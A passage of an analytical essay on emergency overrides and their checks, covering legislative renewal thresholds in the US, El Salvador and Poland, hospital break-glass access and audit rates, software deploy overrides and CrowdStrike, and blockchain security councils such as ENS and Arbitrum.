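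As Weitzman (2021) explains, majorities in both houses are therefore no longer enough to end an emergency. If every member votes, a president who wants to keep one needs the support of only 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could eventually have ended it. Nobody designed the American arrangement, which arose when the court removed the strong check Congress had attached to a broad presidential power but left the power in place.

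President Trump's emergency of February 2019, which he used to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, shows the effect. Polls that Weitzman cites found that between 52 and 61 per cent of Americans disapproved. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed.

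A majority can also block the vote. The act guarantees a vote within a set number of days on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 Republican leaders in the House passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward this deadline, which protected Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

About fifty national emergencies were in force in early 2026. The oldest is President Carter's declaration of November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, which every president since has renewed. Most of these emergencies exist to impose sanctions on foreigners, and Congress seems content with many of them, so the number exaggerates the danger. But a rule that lets a useful sanctions programme run for decades also lets any other emergency a president declares run that long.

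Senators have proposed a bill that would end each emergency after 30 days unless both houses approve it. A president would then have to win a vote to continue an emergency, whereas even the original 1976 act required opponents to win a vote to end one. A president could also veto this bill, which is Vermeule's objection in practice.

### El Salvador's monthly vote

El Salvador already has a demanding renewal rule. Its constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of all elected deputies to suspend rights for up to 30 days, and the same vote to extend the suspension. In late March 2022, gangs killed 87 people in three days, and President Nayib Bukele asked the Legislative Assembly for a state of emergency. The Assembly approved it on 27 March with 67 of 84 votes and had renewed it more than forty times by the end of 2025.

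The threshold was 56 votes. Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, had won 56 seats in 2021, and its smaller allies provided a margin. The vote could fail only if the president's own side split, so the monthly renewals became much like the empty exercise that Tribe and Gudridge had predicted.

Under Ackerman's escalator, the 80 per cent stage would have begun in the autumn of 2022, when a renewal would have needed 68 of the 84 deputies. If the same 67 had voted for it, the renewal would have failed by one vote and the emergency would have lapsed. This is weak evidence for the escalator, because a government that needs one more deputy can usually find one. Even if it couldn't, the falling threshold would have required only 59 votes two months later, provided there had been another attack.

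After the election of February 2024, the escalator would have been no obstacle. Nuevas Ideas won 54 of 60 seats, or 90 per cent, with about 71 per cent of the vote. In June 2023, during the emergency, the Assembly had cut the number of seats from 84 to 60 and changed how it allocated them. Ackerman's oversight committees would not have worked either, because only three deputies from outside the president's alliance remained to sit on them.

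Many Salvadorans would say the rule worked. Official figures show homicides falling from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024, and Bukele won re-election with about 85 per cent of the vote. A supermajority rule is supposed to let an emergency continue when support is overwhelming. But the government arrested more than 80,000 people, and Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 who were innocent. The detainees and their families needed protection from a popular policy, and a supermajority rule can't protect them when almost nobody in the legislature speaks for them. Courts might have protected them, but the Assembly had dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021, almost a year before the emergency.

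### Which threats a threshold stops

A renewal threshold is a good defence against emergencies that continue through neglect. Most of the American emergencies would probably survive a vote, but someone would have to request one, and the forgotten emergencies would lapse. The threshold also prevents renewal by a leader who has lost the legislature's support, or whose party has a majority below the threshold and can't win votes from other members. Those cases are common enough to justify the rule.

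Ackerman's voting rule does not prevent abuse in the first days of an emergency. Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea was over in six hours, well within the week that Ackerman gives the executive before the first vote. A government that used that week to arrest legislators might never face an honest vote, whatever percentage the constitution required. Preventing early abuse requires other limits, such as a narrow list of powers and courts that stay open.

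The threshold is also no stronger than the rule for changing it. If Congress enacted the escalator as a statute, a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary majorities with the president's signature, so keeping an emergency in force would effectively require far less than 80 per cent of the vote. Putting the escalator in a constitution protects it only from majorities too small to amend the constitution. In January 2025 El Salvador's Assembly gave itself the power to amend the constitution immediately with the votes of three-quarters of its members. Six months later, with the emergency still in force, it abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3.

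Poland's constitution guards against this by forbidding changes to the constitution, the election laws and the emergency laws themselves during an emergency. It also sets a fixed time limit, under which the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days and the lower house can extend it once, for up to 60 more. Ackerman dislikes this limit because a real crisis may outlast it, and he thinks that gap between law and reality invites lawlessness. But a fixed limit is the only one of these rules that would have ended the emergency on time against a party with 90 per cent of the seats.

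In 2021, Poland's government declared an emergency along the border with Belarus to keep out migrants, journalists and aid workers. The emergency ended after three months, as the constitution required, but by then parliament had passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister keep the area closed.

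## How do break-glass procedures work, and does reviewing them afterwards prevent abuse?

A break-glass procedure is an emergency override in a computer system that grants access at once and records it for later review. Many hospitals use one because a doctor with an unconscious patient may have only minutes to act. Staff can override the normal limits on who may open a patient's record, and the hospital checks later whether they had a good reason.

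Hospitals need break-glass procedures because treatment is often too unpredictable for strict access rules. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that in a crisis, having the information matters more than privacy. Hystad's study of access to Norwegian patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), notes that most safety-critical systems, such as those of banks and railways, refuse access when in doubt, whereas hospitals allow it.

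### The procedure step by step

Suppose a doctor on night duty needs the restricted psychiatric record of a patient who has arrived unconscious. A full procedure has eight steps:

1. The hospital prepares an emergency role in advance. This is a set of permissions that stays inactive until someone claims it, and the hospital decides which staff may do so.
2. The doctor sees a warning and states a reason. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes systems that also ask users to prove their identity again, which makes it harder for a passer-by to use a computer that someone left logged in.
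3. The record opens at once, without anyone's approval. Some Norwegian systems open only part of it, and the doctor has to repeat the override to see more.
4. The system alerts someone else, such as the doctor's superior or a privacy officer. If the alert arrives quickly, that person can step in while the doctor is still using the record.
5. The access expires. At Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway, exceptional access lasted one day by default, although users could choose a longer period themselves.
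6. A log records who opened what and when, and the doctor can't alter it. The American certification rule in ONC's *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information* goes further. The record software itself must be unable to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect tampering.
7. Somebody other than the doctor compares the log with the patient's treatment and decides whether the doctor had a good reason.
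8. The hospital withdraws any access that has not expired and resets the emergency role. If the doctor misused it, the hospital can also take away the right to use it again.

The doctor can get access without anyone else's approval, so the effective threshold is one person. The hospital relies on accountability afterwards instead of prior permission, since the doctor knows that someone may ask about the access. This is reasonable if waiting would usually do more harm than an occasional misuse and reviewers have a realistic chance of finding misuse.

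### How often staff break the glass

A 2005 Portuguese law protected genetic information, and the ethics commission of Hospital S. João in Porto authorised eleven doctors to read reports containing it. From May 2009, any other doctor who tried to open such a report saw a warning and could either go back or give a reason and continue. The system logged the attempt either way and sent a weekly summary to the doctor's superior.

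Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, compared the first 15 weeks with the same period in 2008. Doctors outside the authorised group made 385 attempts. They went ahead with 208 (54 per cent) and abandoned 177 (46 per cent), which nothing would have stopped before the warning existed.

Farinha and colleagues also report that access by unauthorised doctors fell from 17 to 11 per cent of the available genetic reports. This is weaker evidence, because the number of reports had tripled. Attempts by these doctors doubled, from roughly 190 to 385, and they went ahead 208 times, slightly more than the total for the year before. Access by the authorised doctors, who saw no warning, fell by a similar proportion relative to the number of reports.

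The most common reason doctors gave was urgency, but nobody reported how many of the 208 cases were urgent. Turning back also doesn't prove that a doctor was merely curious. Of the 130 unauthorised doctors, 83 went ahead at least once and 98 turned back at least once, so 51 did both. Some who turned back may have needed the report but feared trouble. In a Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1 per cent of respondents had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the access would be logged.

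Norwegian hospitals have used exceptions far more heavily. Their record systems had both an emergency override and a general exception for staff with a legitimate need that the normal permissions did not cover. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one hospital's logs and found that staff used these mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large, and the reasons in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 per cent of users had authorised themselves and together had opened the records of about half of 100,000 patients.

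Hystad found the same pattern at Sørlandet in 2013, where only one exception in about 190 was an emergency. The largest category was internal control and quality assurance, followed by enquiries from the clinician treating the patient. These are predictable parts of hospital work, which suggests that most exceptions filled gaps in the ordinary permissions. But the recorded reasons are unreliable. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason.

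Patients can use a code to restrict access to their records in My Health Record, Australia's national system of online health summaries. Doctors and pharmacists may override the code if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. *Implementation of the My Health Record System*, a 2019 report by the Australian National Audit Office, found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2 per cent of cases. The other cases look more like confusion than snooping, because there was nothing to override.

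The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation each time. Some clinics and pharmacies never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the agency reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020) acknowledges that the agency had taken no further steps over incorrect use.

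The regulator, OAIC, then surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies, all of which had used the override in 2022. *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, published in June 2024, reports the results. Of the 222 that answered whether they had used the override, 145 said they had not. Fewer than 13 per cent reviewed their access logs. More than 63 per cent selected no reason that matched the emergency clause, though this probably includes the 84 that believed they never used the override. Only 5 per cent gave no lawful reason, and 65 organisations said the patient had consented, which makes the access lawful but not an emergency.

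| Setting | Period | Overrides | What the records show about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital S. João, Porto | 15 weeks, 2009 | 208 | Urgency was the most common reason |
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, reported by Hystad | One month | 54,096 general, 67 emergency | The general exceptions made up 17% of all record openings |
| Sørlandet hospital, Norway | Two months, 2013 | 33,397 general, 180 emergency | Mostly predictable hospital work |
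| My Health Record, Australia | 2022 | 6,557 | Many clinics and pharmacies did not know of their own use |

None of these studies checked each override against the patient's treatment, so we can't tell from them what share was justified. They also show that most organisations could not have worked out that share themselves.

### What reviewers can expect to catch

Suppose that staff make 1,000 overrides a month, of which 10 are abusive. Reviewers check a random 5 per cent, and recognise 80 per cent of the abuse they look at. The average number of cases they catch each month is

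10 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4

When reviewers check a sample of 50 overrides a month, they catch nobody in about two months out of three. If there were only 20 overrides a month, one of them abusive, and reviewers checked them all, they would have an 80 per cent chance of catching it.

The smaller system is also fairer to honest staff. If reviewers wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the honest users they check, they make about one false accusation a month in the larger system, more than twice the number of abusers they catch. In the smaller system, they make fewer than half as many false accusations as correct ones.

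Review can also prevent abuse by discouraging it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, treat auditing as a game in which a would-be snooper weighs the gain from getting away with it against the loss if reviewers find out. If p is the chance that they find out, snooping pays when

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

In the larger system p is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, so the loss must be at least 24 times the gain to deter anyone. In the smaller system p is 80 per cent, so a loss a quarter the size of the gain is enough. Losing a job may well be 24 times as bad as satisfying one's curiosity is good, but someone selling a celebrity's records could decide to take the risk.

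Real workloads make thorough review difficult. Sørlandet had about 16,800 exceptions a month. Checking 5 per cent of them, about 840 cases, would take 140 hours at ten minutes each, which is roughly a full-time job. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation, also found that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital and that auditing even a few per cent would be a very large job. Full review is more realistic where emergency requests are a separate category. Sørlandet's 90 emergency overrides a month would take only 15 hours to review at the same rate. *User Audits*, from the American health-record exchange network Hixny, describes reviews of every emergency request made through the network.

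Hospitals can therefore improve review by reducing the need for overrides. The best way is to give staff ordinary access to the records they predictably need. Giving everyone wider access also reduces overrides, but it removes some of the protection that access restrictions provide. Sørlandet gave wider access than it had intended, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome.

### Choosing which cases to review

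Reviewers can select cases to examine instead of choosing them at random. If the 50 they selected included half of the 10 abusive ones, they would catch four a month instead of 0.4 for the same work.

*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) tries to find such cases in a log from the Academic Medical Center, a large hospital in Amsterdam. Its method sorts users into groups, profiles how each person and each group uses the break-glass procedure, and measures how far individuals differ from their peers. The hospital's own experts found the profiles easy to understand and helpful for investigating suspicious behaviour, but this does not show that abuse fell. The method could also miss a bad habit that a whole department shares.

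Another approach is to check whether the employee has a connection to the patient. *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025) describes Sørlandet's current procedure, which compares each access with the employee's job history and the patient's hospital stays. This could expose a shared habit that peer comparison would miss, but quality checks and other legitimate office work may also lack an obvious connection to a patient's stay.

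It is hard to tell how much abuse such methods miss. In a pilot in Oslo, software searched 7.3 million record openings and identified 29 as possible misuse. Yet in surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6 and 17.6 per cent of staff had read confidential information without a professional reason. The surveys and the pilot measure different things, but 29 cases still looks low. Hedda, Malin and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) that researchers have rarely tested whether the usual rules, such as flagging access to a relative's or co-worker's record, find inappropriate behaviour.

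Warnings can make limited reviewing more effective. In 2018 Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee introduced a pop-up that asks users to justify opening the records of celebrities and other public figures. Yan and colleagues asked when such warnings should appear. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss from being discovered is four times the gain from snooping, and that reviewers can check 10 per cent of suspicious accesses and recognise all the abuse they check. If they choose which accesses to check at random, the expected gain from snooping (0.9 × 1) still exceeds the expected loss (0.1 × 4).

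Now suppose the system warns 40 per cent of the users who trigger an alert, and reviewers check a quarter of those warned and nobody else. They still check 10 per cent of the users who trigger an alert. But a warned snooper now faces an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is more than the expected gain of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and gives up. The warnings therefore stop four in ten attempts without any extra reviewing.

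Snoopers who receive no warning go ahead safely, and warnings may scare off some honest users. Yan and colleagues accounted for this deterrence of honest users in their model and still found that warnings helped the auditor when they applied the model to 10 million real accesses at Vanderbilt. However, the snoopers' reactions came from the model, so the result depends on people calculating as it assumes.

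### Emergency changes to running software

Software operators face a similar choice when a faulty program takes a service down. Normally, a second engineer reviews each change and automated tests run before it reaches users. Waiting for these checks could prolong the outage, so many operators keep a way to skip them.

Google Cloud's documentation describes a break-glass procedure for Binary Authorization, a service that stops software from starting on a customer's servers unless it meets the customer's policy. The policy might require proof that the software has passed certain tests. In an emergency, an engineer can add a break-glass label to the deployment request. The software then starts even if it violates the policy, and an audit log records the override.

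The label covers only some of the eight steps. It does not require a reason, and nobody hears about its use promptly unless the customer has set up an alert. It also has no time limit, so if the engineers leave it in their configuration after the outage, later copies of the software can start without passing the check. The customer has to add the missing steps, including a full review of the emergency change and a deadline for removing the label.

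A permanent fast channel with fewer checks creates a related risk, as the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 showed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, was sending out a routine update, and nobody had declared an emergency or used a break-glass procedure.

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it also sent out small files of detection data to keep up with new threats, and it didn't release these in stages. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, one of these files relied on 21 input values, while the program supplied only 20. A faulty checking tool let the file through, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value.

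CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. Many could no longer start properly, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

CrowdStrike had a good reason for the fast channel, since new attacks can spread before a slow release is complete. But the channel was always open, so nobody had to explain why a particular file was too urgent for a staged release. Norway's general exception had a similar weakness, because it began as a way around the normal permissions but came to be used routinely.

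### When the reviewer has no power over the user

Reviewing overrides afterwards deters abuse only if the damage can be undone and the person who used the override remains answerable to the reviewer. Otherwise, that person may keep what they gained or escape the penalty that was supposed to outweigh it.

Hospitals can only partly undo the harm when someone misuses break-glass access. They can close the record again and sometimes stop the information from spreading, but they can't make someone forget a diagnosis. They rely mainly on the fact that a doctor who misuses the override can lose their job and licence. That doesn't apply to an outsider with a stolen password, whose access will be logged under the password owner's name.

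Everyone could see the theft from Beanstalk, but the money was gone and the developers had no power over the thief. Blockchain emergency councils and people who can bypass approvals for AI systems raise the same concern if they can move money or copy files in ways that can't be undone.

Someone with enough political power can remove the reviewer, as Hindenburg did in July 1930 when he dissolved the Reichstag for annulling his decree. Anyone who can use an override should therefore have no control over the log, or over the reviewer's job and budget. A hospital can easily arrange this for a junior doctor, but it is much harder to arrange for the chief executive or the administrator who maintains the log.

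## Is it safer to make pausing easier than changing?

Even if nobody can punish the person who uses an override, designers can limit what it allows. Many let a few people stop a system but require many more to change it. These different approval requirements are called asymmetric thresholds. At the rollup Scroll, according to L2BEAT, any three of twelve keyholders could pause the network, but nine had to agree to change its code. Arguments about who may order an AI system stopped are often based on the same idea.

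Suppose an attack starts at night, and each of the twelve has an even chance of answering within an hour and agreeing that it is real. At least three will do so 98 per cent of the time, but at least nine only 7 per cent of the time. But a threshold of three is also easier for corrupt keyholders to reach. If each is corruptible with probability 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least three are, compared with 1.7 in 10 million for at least nine. A threshold of three is therefore sensible only if a corrupt group can't do much with a pause.

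### The case for easy pauses

The argument for asymmetric thresholds has three premises:

1. Delay is costly in an emergency, so a few people should be able to act before the rest respond.
2. A pause can be reversed, so a mistaken one does little lasting damage.
3. A pause gives its holder little, so few people would bother to capture the power.

But a pause also delays everyone who depends on the system. If a hospital shuts down its patient records because of a suspected break-in, doctors can't look up allergies or drug histories. On a lending platform, borrowers who can't repay during a pause may owe more interest. Urgency justifies a pause only if carrying on would do more harm than stopping.

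Restarting a system also doesn't give people back the time they lost. If a government bans a newspaper for the last two weeks of an election campaign, it can lift the ban the day after the vote, but readers will already have voted without the newspaper's coverage of those two weeks.

A pause can give its holder a lot, and this is the easiest point to get wrong. Suppose the people who hold a network's pause key own one of two lending services that run on it. By freezing the other service for a few days, they could drive away its customers without stealing anything. They could also demand a fee to unfreeze it, as high as the damage a longer freeze would do. Hindenburg gained a great deal from a kind of pause when he dissolved the Reichstag, since nobody could annul his decrees for up to three months.

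### How sure should people be before they act?

Let H be the extra harm if people do nothing in a real emergency, and C the harm if they act when there is none. If the probability of an emergency is p, doing nothing costs p × H on average and acting costs (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + H)

If H is 100 and a needless pause does 1 unit of harm, pausing is worthwhile when p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A needless change to the system might do 50 units of harm, because hurried new code can contain faults of its own, so a change is worthwhile only when p is above 50/150, or about 33 per cent. Three worried keyholders may be enough to establish a 1 per cent chance of an attack, but it is reasonable to want more people to examine the evidence for a 33 per cent chance.

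At the 1 per cent level, the rule would recommend pausing even if 99 pauses in a hundred were needless. This is correct if C is 1, but the people who decide often don't bear the cost. An engineer who expects blame for a theft but not for an outage will pause too readily, and a company that loses fees during an outage will wait too long. An attacker who wants a pause can also create a 1 per cent doubt quite easily.

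The cost of a pause also grows with time. If a needless pause costs 1 a day, its length determines how much justification it needs:

| Length of pause | Cost if needless | Probability of emergency needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1% |
| 7 days | 7 | 7% |
| 14 days | 14 | 12% |
| 50 days | 50 | 33% |
| 180 days | 180 | 64% |

By day 50, the pause has caused as much loss as the change and needs the same justification. The earlier losses can't be undone, and another day adds a loss of only 1. But a pause only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to find and repair the fault. If one more day has a 2 per cent chance of producing the repair, it saves an average of 2 in a real emergency, not 100. That day is then justified only if the probability of a real emergency is at least 1/(1 + 2), again about 33 per cent.

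This is a good argument for expiry dates. Without them, the people who began a pause on a 1 per cent suspicion can let it run for months without justifying the total harm it does. The same argument supports renewal thresholds that rise over time, like Ackerman's. A network might let three keyholders stop it for three days, six for a fortnight and nine for longer. After the first three days, members who were asleep when the alarm came have had time to look at the evidence, so there is less reason to let three people decide.

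### Who should be able to lift a pause?

If lifting a pause takes nine of twelve approvals, any four members can keep the system frozen. If it takes only three, three corrupt members can restart the system during a real attack. An expiry date helps because the pause then ends even if nobody can gather the votes to lift it. But the people who paused the system must not be able to pause it again right away, or they could keep it frozen indefinitely.

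Optimism, another rollup, divides these powers between two bodies. According to L2BEAT, the foundation that supports the network can pause it without the ten signatures that the thirteen-member security council needs to act. The pause expires after six months, and the foundation can't repeat it without the council's explicit approval. If the foundation abuses the power, the council can lift the pause early and take the power away.

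This is a good arrangement on the whole, because the body that can act fastest can't extend its own pause. But six months is a long time. If each day of the pause does 1 unit of harm, six months is justified only when the chance of a real emergency is at least 64 per cent. The council may also fail to lift the pause sooner, since four absent or friendly members are enough to prevent ten signatures.

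### The ENS council: a power to cancel

A blockchain security council is a committee whose members each hold a digital key. The blockchain system's software carries out certain commands if enough members sign them, but it cannot check their reasons. Many of these systems belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and software carries out the proposals that pass. A council can step in when a vote would take too long, or when an attacker has obtained enough votes to pass a proposal, as one did at Beanstalk.

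ENS, the Ethereum naming system, set up its council in 2024 to protect its treasury. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council* calculated that buying enough votes to seize the treasury could return up to three times what the votes cost. A proposal that wins a vote takes effect after two days, and the council can cancel it during that wait.

In ENS's existing software, anyone with permission to cancel proposals could also add them to the queue. A captured council could therefore have used this permission to send itself the treasury. To prevent this, alextnetto.eth proposed making the council act through a small program that could pass on only the command to cancel. This limit is much stronger than a promise because the council's signatures can't override it.

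But a captured council could still cancel every proposal, including one to remove it. Under the original 4-of-8 rule, whoever controlled four keys could have blocked every DAO proposal and demanded payment to stop. The designers acknowledged most of this danger and relied on an expiry date. After two years, anyone could switch off the council's power, and an attacker couldn't extend that deadline, though two years is a long time to be exposed to blackmail.

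The expiry date led to a dispute in 2026. avsa.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, proposed renewing the council for another two years with one member replaced. The renewal passed a preliminary vote but failed the binding one after Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS, voted against it. According to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026), he controlled about half of all delegated votes. Johnson said he supported having a council, but not with those members.

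katherine.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, then proposed electing a new council under a 5-of-8 threshold. The winners included Johnson and one of the sharpest critics of ENS's concentration of power. Johnson put the final proposal to a vote on the day he submitted it, citing the approaching deadline. When a delegate complained that members should have had at least 12 hours to discuss it, he replied that it only carried out what they had already approved. On 20 July, four days before the old council's power expired, ENS (2026) reported that the proposal had passed.

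An expiry date therefore takes power from the council and gives some of it to anyone who can block the renewal. Johnson could not use his votes to keep the old council in office, but he could use them to make the DAO choose between a different council and none. A council that expires is still better than a permanent one, because the dispute took place in public and the council's members had to agree to a stricter charter. For example, they may cancel proposals that violate the ENS constitution or that win through fraud or vote-buying, but not those that are merely controversial. The software can't enforce that distinction, so the members also sign a binding agreement with the ENS Foundation.

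### The Arbitrum council: a power to change everything

On Arbitrum, another rollup, any nine of the twelve council members can change the core software immediately. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows this only in "a true security emergency" and requires a full report afterwards. The usual process includes a vote of token holders and typically takes at least 42 days.

Token holders elect the council's members and can reduce its powers or abolish it. But nine members can expel the other three and appoint replacements to serve until the next election. Four members can block any action, so no single organisation should have more than three seats.

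The council also has a slower route, which skips the vote but keeps the waiting periods. Until 2024 this route needed only seven approvals. The emergency route, which needed nine, was meant to let members stop a malicious change, but both routes relied on the same twelve people, so if seven backed the change, only five were left to oppose it. Tally's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) concludes that the real security of the system was therefore 7-of-12. The waiting periods gave little protection either, because users had in effect two days to withdraw their money, while L2BEAT's standard required seven days.

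Token holders voted 188.6 million to 77,000 to raise the slower route's requirement to nine approvals. But the vote beat the minimum turnout by only about 13 million votes, so a fairly small fall in participation would have deadlocked it and left the weakness in place.

Both routes now need approval from nine council members, so nine corrupt members would have no reason to choose the slower one. The delay on the slower route gives users time to react to honest mistakes, but only the written constitution stops the council from using the faster route instead.

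In May 2026 the council used its emergency power for a narrow repair. Someone had found that anyone could send a message that would stop the software from carrying out approved changes to Arbitrum's core. Token holders could still have voted on such changes, but the result would have had no effect until the council repaired the damage. The council blocked that one message. The repair took just over 66 hours, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's report of 24 May, although the members signed and carried it out within 40 minutes of having it ready. This was fast enough because any such message had to wait seven days, but it would have been far too slow to stop a theft in progress.

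### The KelpDAO freeze

A month earlier, the council had used the same power to take ether, Ethereum's currency, out of somebody's account. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which is supposed to be backed by ether. On 18 April 2026, attackers exploited a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, to create about 116,500 unbacked rsETH. jemhs (2026), who advises blockchain projects on legal structure, reports that the attackers obtained assets worth about $292 million. The company behind the bridge technology blamed the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

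About sixty hours later, nine of the twelve council members voted to freeze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that the attackers held on Arbitrum. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11.26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12.26 a.m. that day, so the freeze must have happened on the evening of 20 April.

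The council had no separate power to freeze an account, so it produced something like a pause by using its power to change the whole system. It temporarily changed the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that the program could send a transaction in another person's name without their key. It used this ability to move the ether to an address from which only a further governance decision could release it, then restored the original program. The change, the transfer and the restoration all happened in one step.

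The case for this particular freeze is strong. Nobody seriously doubted the theft, so p was close to 1 and the freeze would pass the C/(C + H) test even with a high C. Waiting for a full vote would almost certainly have lost the money, since the attackers moved another 75,700 ether within hours of the freeze. jemhs adds that the council worked with law enforcement to identify the attackers, touched no other user's assets, and promptly disclosed what it had done.

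The objections are mainly about the power itself. In the replies to the foundation's post, Robby Greenfield supported the decision but pointed out that the council could use the same method to impersonate anyone. Other replies asked who may request a freeze and what evidence the council needs, because Arbitrum had published no criteria. The council's action that night was narrow in scope, as one defender argued, but the software would have let the same nine members do far more.

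It is also doubtful whether the constitution covered this case. Its example of an emergency is a serious flaw that threatens a chain governed by the DAO, but the attackers exploited a weakness in another company's bridge. The words "such as" before the example leave some room for other emergencies. jemhs recommends that a charter state whether the council may act when thieves bring in money stolen elsewhere, and forbid the council to intervene in ordinary commercial disputes.

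### Why the freeze was hard to end

By late April, the freeze was costing innocent people money. Aave, a large lending platform, had as much as $230 million in bad debt, and delegates noted that some of its users were paying interest while they waited. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the DAO to release the ether to a joint recovery effort for the victims.

Then lawyers for families with unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on the DAO. The families' claims total more than $877 million, according to Unchained. The lawyers argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property and could go towards the judgments. Supporters of the release replied that a thief doesn't own what he steals.

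The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 90.96 per cent backed the release in a preliminary vote. On 8 May a federal court in New York allowed a binding vote on moving the ether to an Aave company, but the restraint on the ether would still apply after the transfer. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* explains that the ruling did not settle who owned the ether.

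The council meant to preserve the ether until the DAO could decide what to do with it. But putting it in one known place, under an organisation that lawyers could serve with papers, also made it much easier for other people to claim. After that, the DAO could no longer end the freeze on its own.

Expiry dates work badly for this kind of freeze. When a pause on a whole network ends, everyone gets their normal access back, but if this freeze had ended automatically, the hackers would have got the ether. jemhs suggests that the council should reverse an emergency action as far as possible unless the DAO ratifies it within a set period, such as 30 days. A vote under Arbitrum's full procedure can end within that time if it starts promptly, but the result usually takes effect only after at least 42 days. The deadline should therefore apply to the vote, so that the council doesn't reverse a freeze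 that token holders have just approved. If ratification failed, the ether could go to a court or a neutral custodian so that the hackers didn't benefit.

The council appears to have used the method again on 30 October. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council froze 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, linked to a hack of the exchange Binance. Basis Desk labels its articles as AI-generated under an editor's oversight, so this needs better confirmation. If the report is right, the council reused a method that critics had feared would become a precedent after about six months, though again to freeze stolen money.

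Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that a court in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone gave holders of the hacked funds six weeks to hand them over. The page showed ether at $1,704 on 1 December, down from roughly $2,300 at the time of the KelpDAO freeze. At that price, 30,766 ether would be worth about $52 million, or $19 million less than in April. Ending a freeze doesn't reverse that loss for an owner who would have sold in the meantime.

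### Five councils compared

L2BEAT, which monitors and rates rollups, assessed five councils in July 2026. Scroll's had already gone by then.

| Network | Approvals for an emergency change | Who can pause quickly | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | No separate pause power | Token holders |
| Optimism | 10 of 13, plus the foundation | The foundation alone | Token holders |
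| Celo | 6 of 8, plus the developer cLabs | Optimism's foundation, through a shared pause | No election |
| Taiko | 7 of 9 | No separate pause power described | Taiko's team |
| Scroll (dissolved) | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Scroll |

L2BEAT rates Arbitrum's council highly for independence. Elections bring in members who can check the code themselves, and the network's operator can't count on any of them to sign automatically. But because members check the code, an action takes at least 24 hours on average. Under pressure, they may check less carefully, and an attacker could invent an emergency to hurry them into approving something malicious.

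L2BEAT therefore recommends moving the power to pause from councils to the company that operates the network. The company could stop the network or block an attacker's transactions at once, giving the council time to examine a permanent repair. This makes good use of the difference between pausing and changing, but an operator that can block one customer's transactions can also block a competitor's. L2BEAT says the operator's pause should expire automatically after a reasonable time. This would prevent an endless freeze, but a few days might be enough to ruin a competitor, so the operator should also have to explain each block and be penalized for misuse.

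Asymmetric thresholds don't help if important decisions bypass them, as happened at Scroll. The team kept a separate power to adjust fees, and over six days it raised them enough that users heavily overpaid. The council was formally responsible for protecting users from such abuse, but nobody had given it the means to monitor fees. The team later decided on its own to dissolve the council. L2BEAT thinks token holders should have voted on this and had at least 30 days before it took effect, instead of the standard seven.

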